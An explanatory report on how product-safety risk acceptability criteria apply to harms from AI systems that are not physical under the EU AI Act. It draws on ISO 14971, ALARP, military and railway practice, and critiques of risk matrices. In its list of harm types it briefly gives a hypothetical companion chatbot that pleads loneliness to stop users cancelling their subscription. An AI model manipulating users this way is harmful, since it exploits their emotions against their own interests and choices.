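# Setting risk acceptability criteria for non-physical AI harms

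## What are acceptable risk and non-physical harm?

A risk acceptability criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, for judging whether a manufacturer may leave a product's remaining risk as it is. Makers of medical devices, machinery and household appliances routinely use such rules. They estimate how likely a product is to hurt people and how badly, change the design to make it less dangerous, and then check the remaining risk against the criterion. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies this procedure to "high-risk" AI systems, including systems for sorting job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. Few of these systems can physically injure anyone, but they can discriminate, manipulate, invade privacy, or take decisions away from people. It is not obvious how much of this non-physical harm is acceptable, or even whether the question makes sense.

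### The vocabulary of product safety

The usual definitions come from ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which two international standards bodies wrote for the committees that draft safety standards. An electric kettle can illustrate how the terms relate.

Boiling water is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. A full kettle near the edge of a counter, with its cord hanging down and a small child in the room, is a hazardous situation, because the hazard can reach someone. If the child pulls the cord and is scalded, the scald is the harm. Severity is how bad a harm is if it occurs, and for a scald it ranges from reddened skin to death. Risk combines that severity with the probability that the harm occurs. That probability depends on how often a child is in the kitchen with a full kettle, how often the kettle then tips over, and whether anyone can still pull the child away.

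A kettle manufacturer can shorten the cord, lock the lid and print a warning. Some people will still scald themselves, because a kettle has to boil water. The risk that remains after these measures is the residual risk, and the manufacturer needs a criterion to decide whether it is low enough. A hypothetical criterion is no more than one scald a year needing hospital treatment for every million kettles in use.

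An ISO/IEC guide defines tolerable risk, which it treats as the same as acceptable risk, as a level of risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". It defines safety as freedom from risks that are not tolerable. Most people take "safety" to mean more than this, so the guide advises against using "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where they add no information. For example, it recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

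ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the standard usually cited as ISO 14971, also sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk. It requires device makers to set objective criteria for acceptability but leaves the levels to them. It acknowledges that patients, doctors, companies and governments can value the same risk differently. How people perceive a risk also depends on whether the exposure seems involuntary, whether the cause is poorly understood and whether the risk falls on a vulnerable group. All three factors could apply when an opaque ranking system turns down a disabled applicant.

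### What the definition of harm lets in

Hazard, risk and safety are all defined in terms of harm. A hazard is a source of harm, a risk is the probability and severity of harm, and safety is the absence of intolerable risk. So if the definition of harm excludes an effect, no step of the procedure will cover it.

An ISO/IEC guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and ISO uses the same words for medical devices. The guide's 1999 edition had a narrower definition, which Electropedia's *harm* (2013) reproduces and which began with "physical injury". Dropping "physical" leaves more room for psychological injury. But a woman whom a recruitment system rejects because of her sex has still suffered no harm in the guide's sense unless the rejection makes her ill. With the same exception, software that rejected every female applicant would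 pose no risk to them.

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk in almost the same words as the engineers' Guide 51, combining how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. But Article 9, which requires the residual risk of a high-risk system to be acceptable, covers risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". These rights are chiefly those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as the rights to private life, freedom of expression and equal treatment. The Act therefore extends the engineers' formula to fundamental rights, but it has no definition of harm to show how the formula applies to them.

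The borrowing from product safety has a legal reason. CEN/CLC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft European standard on quality management, explains that the AI Act regulates AI through the EU's existing product safety system, which means an AI system is treated as a product or a component of one. The obligations fall mainly on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, much as they fall on the maker of a kettle.

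Standards writers were left to fill the gap. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft by the European standards bodies with publication planned for March 2027, adapts the definition of harm in Guide 51. It defines harm as injury or damage to the health of a person or group, or "interference with fundamental rights". It drops damage to property and the environment, which now counts only where it can lead to injury or such interference. The CEN/CLC draft still included property and the environment in its definition seven months earlier, so the wording could change again before publication.

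### Four kinds of non-physical harm

Non-physical harm is any harm other than bodily injury or damage to property or the environment. Four kinds often come up in connection with AI. They fall on affected persons, meaning anyone a system affects, whether or not they use it. The definitions below are working definitions, since none of the four kinds has a single agreed meaning.

- **Discrimination** is treating people worse because of a characteristic that the law protects, such as sex, ethnic origin or disability, or applying a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages people with that characteristic without good reason. A system that has learned from a company's past hiring marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, and so marks down mothers.
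- **Manipulation** is steering someone's choice by exploiting a weakness or working around their judgement, where an honest adviser would give reasons. A companion chatbot pleads loneliness whenever a user tries to cancel the subscription.
- **Loss of autonomy** is a reduction in a person's ability to make their own decisions and act on them. Manipulation is one cause, but there need be no trickery. An employment office assigns jobseekers to training courses on a model's recommendation, and no caseworker will discuss an alternative.
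- **Loss of privacy** is losing control over what others can find out about one's life. Monitoring software infers from an employee's typing that she is depressed, and her manager reads the result.

Lists of non-physical harms are easier to find than definitions. The fullest recent list comes from data protection law, under which organisations had to assess risks to people's rights even before the AI Act. *What could possibly go wrong?* (Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi, 2025) collects examples from statutes, court judgments and earlier scholarship under the broad heading of "negative consequences". For individuals, these include financial loss, discrimination, psychological and reputational harm, physical harm, "autonomy harm" (such as manipulation and coercion) and chilling effects, where people avoid doing something lawful because they think someone is watching. Examples of harm to society include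 damage to elections and public discourse.

They also list separately the consequences for the organisation that handles the data, such as a fine or a claim for compensation. The separation matters because, they observe, assessors frequently confuse the risk of breaking the law with the risk to people's rights. A system that is unlikely to incur a fine could still pose considerable risk to the people it ranks. Under the AI Act, the risk that a provider has to judge acceptable is the risk to other people.

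The line between physical and non-physical harm is blurred. A loss of privacy can lead to physical harm. One of the cases that Kloza and colleagues use is a dispute before the EU's Court of Justice about a public register of company owners, in which a businessman feared that the published details would expose him and his family to kidnapping when they travelled in Africa. Psychological injury is non-physical, but it can be damage to health, so the safety engineers' definition may already cover it.

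### Interference, violation and damage

Lawyers distinguish between interference, violation and damage, where engineers use the one word "harm". An interference is any restriction of a right, justified or not. A violation is an interference that cannot be justified. European courts decide whether an interference is justified using a proportionality test, under which the measure must have a legitimate aim, be suitable and necessary for that aim, and not be excessive. Damage is what the person suffers as a result, such as lost money, a lost job or distress.

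Suppose a bank runs a model over its customers' transfers to detect fraud. This interferes with every customer's privacy, but if the law provides for the check and the bank looks no further than it needs to, the interference is justified and there is no violation. If the bank uses the same model to work out which customers are pregnant, that would be very hard to justify, and it is a violation even if the bank does nothing with the answer. If the bank then refuses one of them a loan, there is damage as well. Damage can also follow from a justified interference, as when the fraud check freezes an honest customer's account on the day the rent is due.

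Kloza and colleagues similarly distinguish "formal" from "substantive" consequences. A formal consequence is just a breach of data protection law, such as sending someone's data abroad against the rules, and the person may suffer nothing from it. Substantive consequences are those listed above, from financial loss to physical harm. Both count as risks to rights in their scheme. In *Österreichische Post* and two later cases, however, the Court of Justice held that people can claim compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, only if they have suffered actual damage. A formal consequence can therefore be a risk that has come true without entitling the person to compensation.

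*AI Risk Management* sets the threshold for harm as low as possible, because its definition of interference requires no detriment of any kind. Looking at someone's personal information without their consent interferes with their right to privacy even if nothing else happens to them. Covert surveillance can also interfere with the privacy of people who never find out about it. A provider may take people's perceptions into account, but they are not decisive.

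Counting every interference with a fundamental right as harm spares providers from predicting how a court would weigh each case, and may make them less likely to talk themselves out of noticing an interference. But it also means that the bank's lawful fraud check harms every customer each time it runs, so "harm" includes things a judge would approve of, unlike physical harms such as scalds. The choice also fits poorly with the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, but covers fundamental rights only when legal obligations protecting them are infringed. A provider following the draft would therefore manage the risk of any interference with these rights but report only breaches of the law protecting them.

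Risk concerns what may or may not happen, whereas "damage" and "violation", as Kloza and colleagues point out, describe something that has already happened. One mistake they find in practice is that assessors describe consequences that are certain to occur as risks. An interference that is part of how a product normally works, like the bank's check, is one of these certain consequences.

### Rights that bend and rights that do not

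Whether an interference can be justified depends first on which right it affects. *AI Risk Management* defines an absolute right as one that nobody may limit under any circumstances, even in a declared emergency. The standard examples are the prohibitions of torture and slavery, and lawyers usually add the freedom to hold a belief, though not the freedom to act on it. Any interference with an absolute right is a violation, whatever good it does. The law permits interference with a qualified right under certain conditions. Privacy and freedom of expression are qualified rights, as are many others that AI systems affect.

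Discrimination and manipulation are harder to classify. EU law allows an employer to defend a neutral rule that happens to disadvantage women if the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, but it allows openly different treatment of men and women only in narrow cases. Most manipulation doesn't interfere with an absolute right. However, some philosophers and lawyers would argue that a system able to change people's beliefs without their noticing interferes with the inner freedom of thought, which is absolute, so no benefit could excuse it.

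Most providers are companies, but fundamental rights primarily bind governments. They bind private bodies where legislation extends them, as data protection and anti-discrimination law do, or where a court has held that they apply directly. *AI Risk Management* calls these "privately enforceable" rights. The legal position can therefore depend on the deployer, the body that uses the system. For example, different rights may apply when a police force uses a face-matching tool than when a supermarket does.

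The kettle manufacturer doesn't face these problems. A scald is bad whoever suffers it, nobody has to weigh legitimate aims to establish that it occurred, and hospitals keep records, so the manufacturer can write a criterion in burns or deaths per million kettles. The job applicant may never learn that a ranking system passed her over. The system's provider could count interferences, violations, people affected or the damage they suffer, but each would give a different figure, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one. It therefore remains unclear which unit could replace deaths in a criterion for non-physical harm.

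## How do device and safety standards decide that a residual risk is acceptable?

ISO 14971 leaves medical device makers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. A companion document, ISO/TR 24971, explains how to choose and apply those criteria, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023) reproduces it word for word. Both ISO documents are current. ISO confirmed ISO 14971:2019 in March 2025, and Singapore confirmed its identical edition of ISO/TR 24971:2020 the same year. Workplace regulators, armed forces and railways accept risks on other grounds, such as the cost of a safety measure, who signs for the risk, or how dangerous the previous system was.

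### Criteria before estimates

A device company's top management first writes a policy on how to set criteria. The policy takes account of the law wherever the company sells the device, international standards, the state of the art, and the concerns of patients, doctors and regulators. The development team then uses the policy to set criteria for the particular device, and records them in a plan before it estimates any risk. According to the guidance, the estimates could otherwise influence the criteria. For example, a team that had already estimated that its device would injure five patients a year might set the limit at six.

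Some criteria are technical limits from other standards, such as the maximum electric current that may leak from a device. Others are comparisons, such as requiring a new device to survive a fall at least as well as a similar one already on sale. Public concern can also produce a criterion. The guidance gives the example of materials from cattle, for which the design must essentially eliminate the risk.

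If a device meets the relevant product standard, the manufacturer can presume that the risks the standard covers are acceptable, unless there is evidence to the contrary. For many hazards, the committee that wrote the standard has therefore already made the decision. The manufacturer's own judgement matters most, and a risk matrix is most useful, where no such standard exists. But van Vroonhoven, the convener of the ISO 14971 working group, stresses in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* that a risk chart "by itself is not the criteria".

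### The two probabilities, P1 and P2

Risk analysis begins with what the device is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it. The team lists the hazards and works out how someone could be exposed to each one. A hazardous situation can arise even when the device works properly. For example, a defibrillator gives the patient an electric shock in normal use.

The guidance suggests splitting the probability of harm into two factors. P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that this situation leads to harm. Multiplying P1 by P2 gives the probability of harm.

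One example in the Bureau of Indian Standards text is a live wire under the cover of a device. For a user to be exposed to it, the insulation has to crack (1 in 100) and fall off (1 in 10), and the user has to switch the device on (1 in 10) and remove the cover (1 in 10). P1 is their product, 1 in 100,000. P2 depends on the harm: 1 in 10 for discomfort, 1 in 100 for a burn and 1 in 1,000 for death. One hazardous situation therefore produces three different risks, and the probability of death is 1 in 100 million. The multiplication assumes that the events are independent. If cracked insulation stops the device working, and users open the cover to see what is wrong, the true probability is higher.

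A hypothetical infusion pump delivers a painkiller into a vein at a set rate. When a nurse opens the pump's door to change the tubing, a clamp should close the tube. In 1 of every 10,000 uses (P1), the clamp fails and the drug flows in freely. The nurse usually notices in time, but in 1 of every 100 such cases (P2), the patient needs treatment for an overdose. Hospitals use the pumps 5 million times a year.

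- Probability of injury per use: 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000
- Expected injuries per year: 5,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 5

The company could get these figures from laboratory tests, simulations, records of earlier pumps or expert judgement. The guidance recommends combining methods, and says that a verbal estimate by experts, such as "unlikely", is preferable to a highly uncertain number. If the company knows only one of the two probabilities, it can cautiously set the other to 1. Without data on how often free flow injures patients, the company would assume that every case does, and would predict 500 injuries a year instead of 5.

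Sometimes nobody can estimate the probability. A worn clamp is a random fault, and tests can show how often it occurs. A software bug is a systematic fault, which causes a failure whenever particular conditions combine and otherwise stays hidden. According to the guidance, there is no consensus on how to calculate the probability of systematic faults. The guidance recommends working to prevent them, and judging the risk by severity alone if no estimate is possible. The recruitment system that marks down applicants with employment gaps has a systematic fault. ISO (2026) has since published separate guidance on machine learning in medical devices, but it doesn't cover large language models or generative AI.

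### Placing the pump in a matrix

The table below uses the guidance's example scales for severity and probability. The company chooses which cells are acceptable, and the choices here are invented. "Investigate" means the company must find out whether it can reduce the risk further.

| Probability per use | Negligible: discomfort | Minor: no treatment needed | Serious: treatment needed | Critical: permanent injury | Fatal |
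|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: at least 1 in 1,000 | Investigate | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Probable: at least 1 in 10,000 | Investigate | Investigate | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Occasional: at least 1 in 100,000 | Insignificant | Investigate | Investigate | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Remote: at least 1 in 1 million | Insignificant | Insignificant | **Investigate (original pump)** | Investigate | Unacceptable |
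| Improbable: below 1 in 1 million | Insignificant | Insignificant | **Insignificant (improved pump)** | Investigate | Investigate |

An overdose that needs treatment is a serious injury, and 1 in a million is at the bottom of the "remote" band. A slightly lower estimate would have made the risk "insignificant" without any change to the pump. This sensitivity to small differences in estimates near a band's edge is one of several weaknesses of matrices.

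The guidance lets manufacturers measure probability per use, per device, per hour or within a population, and this choice also affects which cell a risk falls in. If hospitals used the pump ten times as often, it would injure 50 patients a year, but the probability per use would be the same, so the risk would stay in the same cell.

These scales are designed for injuries and have little room for other harms. Van Vroonhoven includes unauthorised access to data among the severity levels, but as damage to property or the environment, alongside lost X-ray images and chemical leaks. The guidance treats the disclosure of health records as a possible eventual cause of injury or property damage, and so doesn't count the loss of privacy as a harm in itself.

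### Reducing the risk

The company now looks for ways to reduce the risk, starting with those that are generally most effective. The first choice is an inherently safer design, such as a hand-operated pump, which cannot give anyone an electric shock. Protective measures such as guards, cut-off valves and alarms come next, and warnings, instructions and training come last.

Suppose the company can't redesign the pump to rule out free flow, but can add a spring clip that pinches the tube if the clamp fails. The clip reduces P1 tenfold, to 1 in 100,000 uses. P2 is still 1 in 100, because the clip doesn't protect a patient once the drug is flowing freely.

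- Probability of injury per use: 1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000
- Expected injuries per year: 5,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.5

This means one injury every two years. The injury is just as severe when it happens, so the risk moves straight down one row in the matrix. The company must verify that the pumps actually have the clip and that it works. It must also look for new risks, since a clip that sticks shut could cut off a drug the patient needs.

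### Benefits and overall residual risk

If a residual risk fails the criteria and further reduction is not practicable, ISO 14971 allows a benefit-risk analysis, in which the company compares the risk with the expected benefits of using the device as intended. ISO defines benefits as those to a person's health, patient management or public health, and the guidance excludes business and economic advantages. The company should also consider whether patients could get the same benefit from something less risky.

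The guidance gives some example conclusions but no formula. In one, burns to some patients from high-frequency surgical equipment are acceptable because the benefit of the surgery is greater. For cochlear implants, which have to last for decades inside the body, the benefit may or may not outweigh the risk. The decision is "essentially a matter of judgment", usually made by a team with clinical and technical knowledge. Comparing health outcomes is already hard, and the guidance gives the example of deciding whether pain or loss of mobility is worse. But the patient who might be hurt by the pump is usually also the person it is treating. With a recruitment system, much of the benefit goes to the employer, while a rejected applicant suffers the harm.

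Finally, the company judges the overall residual risk, meaning all the remaining risks of the device together. It cannot add them up, because they involve different harms and some of the probabilities are much more certain than others. The guidance suggests weighing the overall risk against the benefits, comparing the device with similar ones on the market, or asking experts who are independent of the design team. A device can fail at this stage even if every individual risk has passed, for example because many risks are close to the limit or because two safety instructions conflict. One of the guidance's examples is an X-ray room where staff must never leave an unconscious patient unattended but must also stand behind a screen.

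The method works only if someone can count or at least rank the harm. Experts use their judgement at many points, but they broadly agree on the nature of the injuries they are judging.

### "As far as possible"

The EU's medical device law requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", so reaching an acceptable cell in the matrix is not enough. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* explains that manufacturers should keep adding controls until the risk stops falling or the benefit-risk ratio gets worse. The pump company would therefore have to fit the clip even if it had classed five injuries a year as insignificant. It would then have to consider an alarm as well.

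Specialists disagree about how far this departs from ISO 14971. The consultancy guide *Risk Management for MDR*, from NAMSA, lists negligible risks among the differences, because the ISO guidance lets a company's policy leave them as they are. Van Vroonhoven argues that the 2019 standard and the EU regulations do not differ in content. The disagreement may matter little in practice, because a company's policy has to take account of the law wherever it sells. A company selling in the EU should therefore write the stricter duty into its policy. The European edition of ISO 14971 is now a harmonised standard under the EU device regulations, as the Johner Institute notes, so manufacturers can use it to show that they meet the requirements it covers.

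Taken literally, reducing risk "as far as possible" has no obvious end, because engineers can nearly always add another safeguard. One place to stop is when a safeguard would make the device less useful. The ISO guidance warns that too many alarms can confuse the user, and that an electric surgical tool stops working if its power is reduced too far. Another is the state of the art, which van Vroonhoven suggests looking for in standards that specify up-to-date technical solutions.

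Cost matters much less. The guidance recognises that a safety measure could make a device too expensive for patients to get, but says this must not be a reason to accept unnecessary risk. The duty therefore depends mainly on what is technically achievable, although the manufacturer still needs a way to measure harm to know whether another control has reduced it.

### ALARP and the British figures

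British workplace law gives cost a larger role. Employers and others must reduce many risks to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The leading case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), concerned whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that the owner must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a measure only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

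The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, says its inspectors apply the test without considering what a particular business can afford. An employer cannot choose a much cheaper option that protects people less well unless the cost of the better one is grossly disproportionate. The greater the risk, the more an employer must be willing to spend for each unit of safety, but HSE has no formula for how much more.

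If the pump company applied this test, it would compare the cost of the clip with the 4.5 injuries a year that it prevents. Suppose the company values preventing each injury at £20,000, for a total benefit of £90,000 a year. A clip costing £100,000 a year would exceed that benefit, but not grossly, so the company would have to fit it. It could probably refuse one costing £10 million. Nobody could make this comparison without a monetary value for an injury, or at least a rough sense of its worth.

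Such calculations are rarer than the theory suggests. HSE says most of its judgements probably involve comparing what an employer does with relevant good practice. Whoever established the good practice should already have considered the risks and costs. However, a practice is not necessarily good enough just because everyone in an industry follows it.

ALARP works within outer limits. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions: unacceptable, tolerable if ALARP, and broadly acceptable. It gives the following guideline figures for a person's risk of death.

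| Boundary | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Between unacceptable and tolerable | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Between tolerable and broadly acceptable | 1 in 1 million a year | 1 in 1 million a year |

HSE would normally rule out an activity whose risk is above the upper boundary, whatever its benefits. It would not usually demand further action on a risk below the lower boundary, although the employer must still take any reasonably practicable precautions.

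These figures partly reflect what people already tolerated. According to the consultancy Risktec, HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups already faced. Under a separate limit, HSE treats an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit comes from the risk at a group of industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, which Parliament discussed and ministers judged only just tolerable after improvements.

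HSE says the limits for individuals "rarely bite" because most industries do much better. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, far below the 1 in 1,000 limit. HSE also warns that the figures are guidelines for fatal risks only. In an earlier document on nuclear power, it explains that the same limits need not suit every industry. Companies still widely use the figures as targets. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises this practice.

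Averages can also hide who bears a risk. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Great Britain, a risk within the broadly acceptable region. But some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and endangering their tenants, many of them young. HSE responded with firm enforcement despite the low average.

HSE's framework combines three kinds of criterion. An equity-based criterion sets a maximum risk for everyone, a utility-based one compares costs with benefits, and a technology-based one requires state-of-the-art controls. The equity-based criterion dominates in the unacceptable region and the utility-based one in the other two regions, while the technology-based one matters in all three. The equity-based criterion is the closest to the language of rights, because it assumes that everyone has "unconditional rights to certain levels of protection". But this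 is a right not to be exposed to risk above a maximum, so a worker whose risk stays below that maximum can still die.

### Sign-off by rank

The US military relies more openly on authority. The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), usually called MIL-STD-882E, tells engineers to eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the remaining risks. Someone with sufficient authority must then accept what is left, and separate department instructions specify who that is.

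The higher the risk, the more senior the official who decides whether to accept it. Hardware AI Review's *What Is MIL-STD-882E?*, an unofficial guide, describes a typical arrangement in which a programme manager can accept a medium risk but must refer serious and high risks upwards. The US Air Force's *AFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AFLCMCSUP* (2023) requires a database of the high and serious risks that senior officials have accepted.

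Forbes (2015) explained in a briefing on the standard that representatives of the operators and maintainers can block the acceptance of a high or serious risk, because these users would be exposed to it and the officials buying the system would not. The representatives can't block the acceptance of operational risks, which commanders can accept on their own authority.

Sign-off by rank makes a named person responsible, but it doesn't define how much risk is too much. It still requires measuring harm, because a risk's severity and probability determine how senior the person signing off must be. The current version of the standard dates from September 2023. In 2024 DeLuca described a working group that would recommend whether to revise it, cancel it in favour of a non-government standard, or replace parts of it.

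### Railway baselines

Railway engineers often judge a new system against an old one. The French rule GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*) requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one, so one risk may rise if others fall by enough. For example, a driverless metro could have more accidents at the doors if it had correspondingly fewer collisions.

Under this rule, the original infusion pump would be acceptable if the model it replaced had injured six patients in the same number of uses, and unacceptable if the old model had injured four. Applying the rule requires injury counts for both pumps, but no advance decision about how many injuries are tolerable.

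EU railway law uses a similar comparison as one of three ways to accept a risk. In *Is it safe enough?*, van Veen (2014) explains that a railway can follow established codes of practice, compare the change with a similar system, or estimate the risk explicitly. The method assumes that the existing railway is safe. If it isn't, a comparison with the existing system carries its faults forward. The European railway safety standard *EN 50126-2:2017* (CENELEC, 2018) covers the wider engineering process, and CENELEC confirmed it in September 2022.

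The German railway rule MEM, or minimum endogenous mortality, takes as its baseline the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die, older children and young teenagers, and forbids a new technical system to add noticeably to it. Engineers conventionally set the baseline at 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year and allow one system to add at most 1 per 100,000. The baseline is supposed to exist regardless of what engineers build, but discrimination has no such natural rate because it happens only when people, or the systems they build, make decisions about others.

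## How reliable are severity-probability matrices?

Risk matrices should work best for physical and financial harms, because people can count deaths and dollars. They can then compare a matrix's ranking of risks with a ranking by expected loss (the probability of a loss times its size). In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) showed mathematically that the two rankings often differ. He also noted that little research had tested whether matrices improve decisions.

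### Coarse categories and reversed rankings

The simplest matrix has two rows and two columns. Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, where a severity of 1 is a loss of £1 million, and the company divides both scales at 0.5. A risk is high if it is above 0.5 on both scales, low if it is below 0.5 on both, and medium otherwise.

| Risk | Probability | Severity | Rating | Expected loss |
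|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0.51 | High | 0.26 (£260,000) |
| B | 0.49 | 1.00 | Medium | 0.49 (£490,000) |

A company that dealt with its high risks first would start with A, although B will cost it nearly twice as much on average.

A finer grid makes such errors smaller but can't remove them. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that works through the proofs, explains the geometry. Risks with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, since the more severe ones have to be less probable. The cells' edges are horizontal and vertical, so the curves always cut across them.

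Matrices also give very different risks the same rating, which Cox calls "range compression". If risks are spread evenly over the two-by-two matrix, three pairs in eight will get the same rating, so the matrix can't rank them. The ratings guarantee the right order only when one risk is rated high and the other low, which is true of one pair in eight. Cox says that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs, for example less than 10%.

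The weakest of Cox's conditions for a matrix is that every risk in the top category (red) should be larger than every risk in the bottom one (green). Even this rules out many designs. No red cell can share an edge with a green one, so the matrix needs at least three colours. Red cells also cannot be in the bottom row or the left-hand column, where probability or severity falls to zero.

He added two more conditions. A small increase in probability and severity should not take a risk straight from green to red, and risks of equal size should get the same colour, at least at the extremes. Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets all three conditions. It has green in the left column and bottom row, red in the top right cell, and yellow in the other three cells.

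### When the matrix is worse than a coin toss

The matrix does worst when severe harms are rare and mild ones common, which statisticians call a negative correlation. Cox's example uses the same two-by-two matrix. Suppose that the probability and severity of every risk add up to 0.75:

| Probability | Severity | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.14 |
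| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

Every risk rated medium on this line has a smaller expected loss than every risk rated low. Someone who used the matrix to pick the larger of a medium and a low risk would always be wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time. Cox calls a matrix in this situation "worse than useless".

The pattern in this artificial example is common in practice. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) points out that risk managers have worked hardest to prevent the most serious harms and so have made them rarer. The paper tests Cox's warning on 12 infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood, using data from 1987 to 1996. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, where −1 is a perfect negative correlation.

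Their matrix did better than Cox's example suggests. The medium risks were larger than the low ones, although the low risks themselves varied by a factor of about 1,000. The researchers found a reversal only after they added four invented infections to fill a gap in the data. Negative correlation makes a matrix suspect, but how badly the matrix performs depends on where the actual risks fall.

### The choice of scale

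Analysts also have to choose where each category begins and ends, and what score to give it. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, an article in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, summarises a study of these choices by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel. They examined 30 oil and gas industry papers that recommended matrices and showed them in use. A higher score meant a worse risk in 25 of the papers and a lesser risk in the other five.

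This choice can change the ranking. In the hypothetical example below, an analyst scores two risks from 1 to 5 for likelihood and consequence, and multiplies the scores.

| Risk | 5 is worst | 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|
| X: almost certain, trivial | 5 × 1 = 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Y: unlikely, moderate | 2 × 3 = 6 | 4 × 3 = 12 |

If high scores are bad, Y is the more urgent risk. If low scores are bad, X is. Nothing about the risks has changed.

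Thomas and his colleagues also varied the width of the categories. In all but one case, the ranking depended on the widths they chose, and a small change in width could cause a large change in the ranking. The exception was when they varied the consequence categories and a higher score meant a worse risk. They found no well-established rules for setting the widths, and many companies use the ranges in their own best-practice documents. In one typical scheme, the top category begins at a loss of $20 million, so the scheme treats a loss of that size the same as one of $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo oil well blowout cost BP.

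Ready-made tools also differ in how they rate the same situation. In *Experimental analysis of tools used for estimating risk associated with industrial machines*, researchers at IRSST, a Quebec workplace safety institute, applied 31 tools to the same 20 hazardous situations. EHS Today's *Experimental Analysis of Tools used for Estimating Risk Associated with Industrial Machine* reports wide differences between the tools' ratings.

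### How far raters disagree

Even with the same matrix, people put the same risk in different cells. In *Are We Objective?*, Kosovac, Davidson and Malano (2019) asked 77 professionals at four Melbourne water authorities, all of whom had assessed risks at work, to score seven fictional projects. The participants used their employers' procedures, which multiply likelihood by consequence to give a score of up to 25.

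One project was the replacement of a pipe along a busy road, which is routine work for a water company. Its scores ranged from 1 (low) to 20 (extreme), and the researchers estimated that the middle two-thirds ran from about 3 (low) to 10 (high). For the other six projects, the range covering about 95% of scores stretched from low to extreme. Some of this disagreement may have arisen because each person gave one score to a whole project, and people may have imagined different accidents.

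Carvalho and Melo avoided that problem in *Semi-quantitative Approach in Risk Assessment* by specifying the risks. They gave 44 analysts the same descriptions, pictures and videos of six hazards in an airbag factory, such as slipping or being hit by a forklift truck. The analysts rated each hazard with four methods, two of them simple matrices. Carvalho and Melo measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha for the final risk level was below 0.3, and they counted anything below 0.6 as low.

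Five months later, 39 of the analysts rated the hazards again. They agreed somewhat more with their own earlier ratings than they had with one another's, but alpha was still only between 0.2 and 0.6. Experience and expertise made no apparent difference. The analysts agreed more about severity than about probability, and on some hazards more than 80% of their severity ratings matched. Carvalho and Melo suggest that clear descriptions of the severity levels helped.

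Specialists in aviation and medicine disagree too. *Do experts agree when assessing risks?* (Karanikas and Kaspers, 2016) found low to moderate agreement among 10 accident investigators at a large European airline who assessed 12 real events.

Hospitals often use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team scores each way a process could fail for severity, frequency and how hard the failure is to detect. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes an FMEA of lung radiotherapy at a British centre. Staff first scored 34 possible failures individually. For half of the failures, their scores differed by more than five points on at least one of the three ten-point scales. They then met and agreed on final scores.

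Even if raters agreed, their scores could still be wrong. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* compared an FMEA team's scores for the use of two antibiotics with a hospital trust's database of reported incidents. The team's scores for severity and probability did not correlate significantly with the incident data and were much higher. The team had also left out missed doses, the failure that staff reported most often. But incident databases are an imperfect check, since staff don't report everything that goes wrong.

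### What defenders say

Defenders of matrices mostly accept these criticisms but see a more modest role for the tool. The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) concedes that matrices can produce misleading ratings when inexperienced or biased people use them, but finds them very effective for presenting data and for getting quick results in a well-run workshop. Vatanpour and colleagues also advise against abandoning matrices. They think building one can start a valuable discussion about what could go wrong, as long as the output only informs the decision. Cox himself advises using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements built into them.

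In two online experiments with 2,699 people in total, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021, *How People Understand Risk Matrices*) found that a matrix did not always communicate risk better than a short paragraph of text. People understood the matrix better when the labels on its axes reflected the real steps between categories. For example, if each category is five times as likely as the last, 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 are better labels than 1 to 5.

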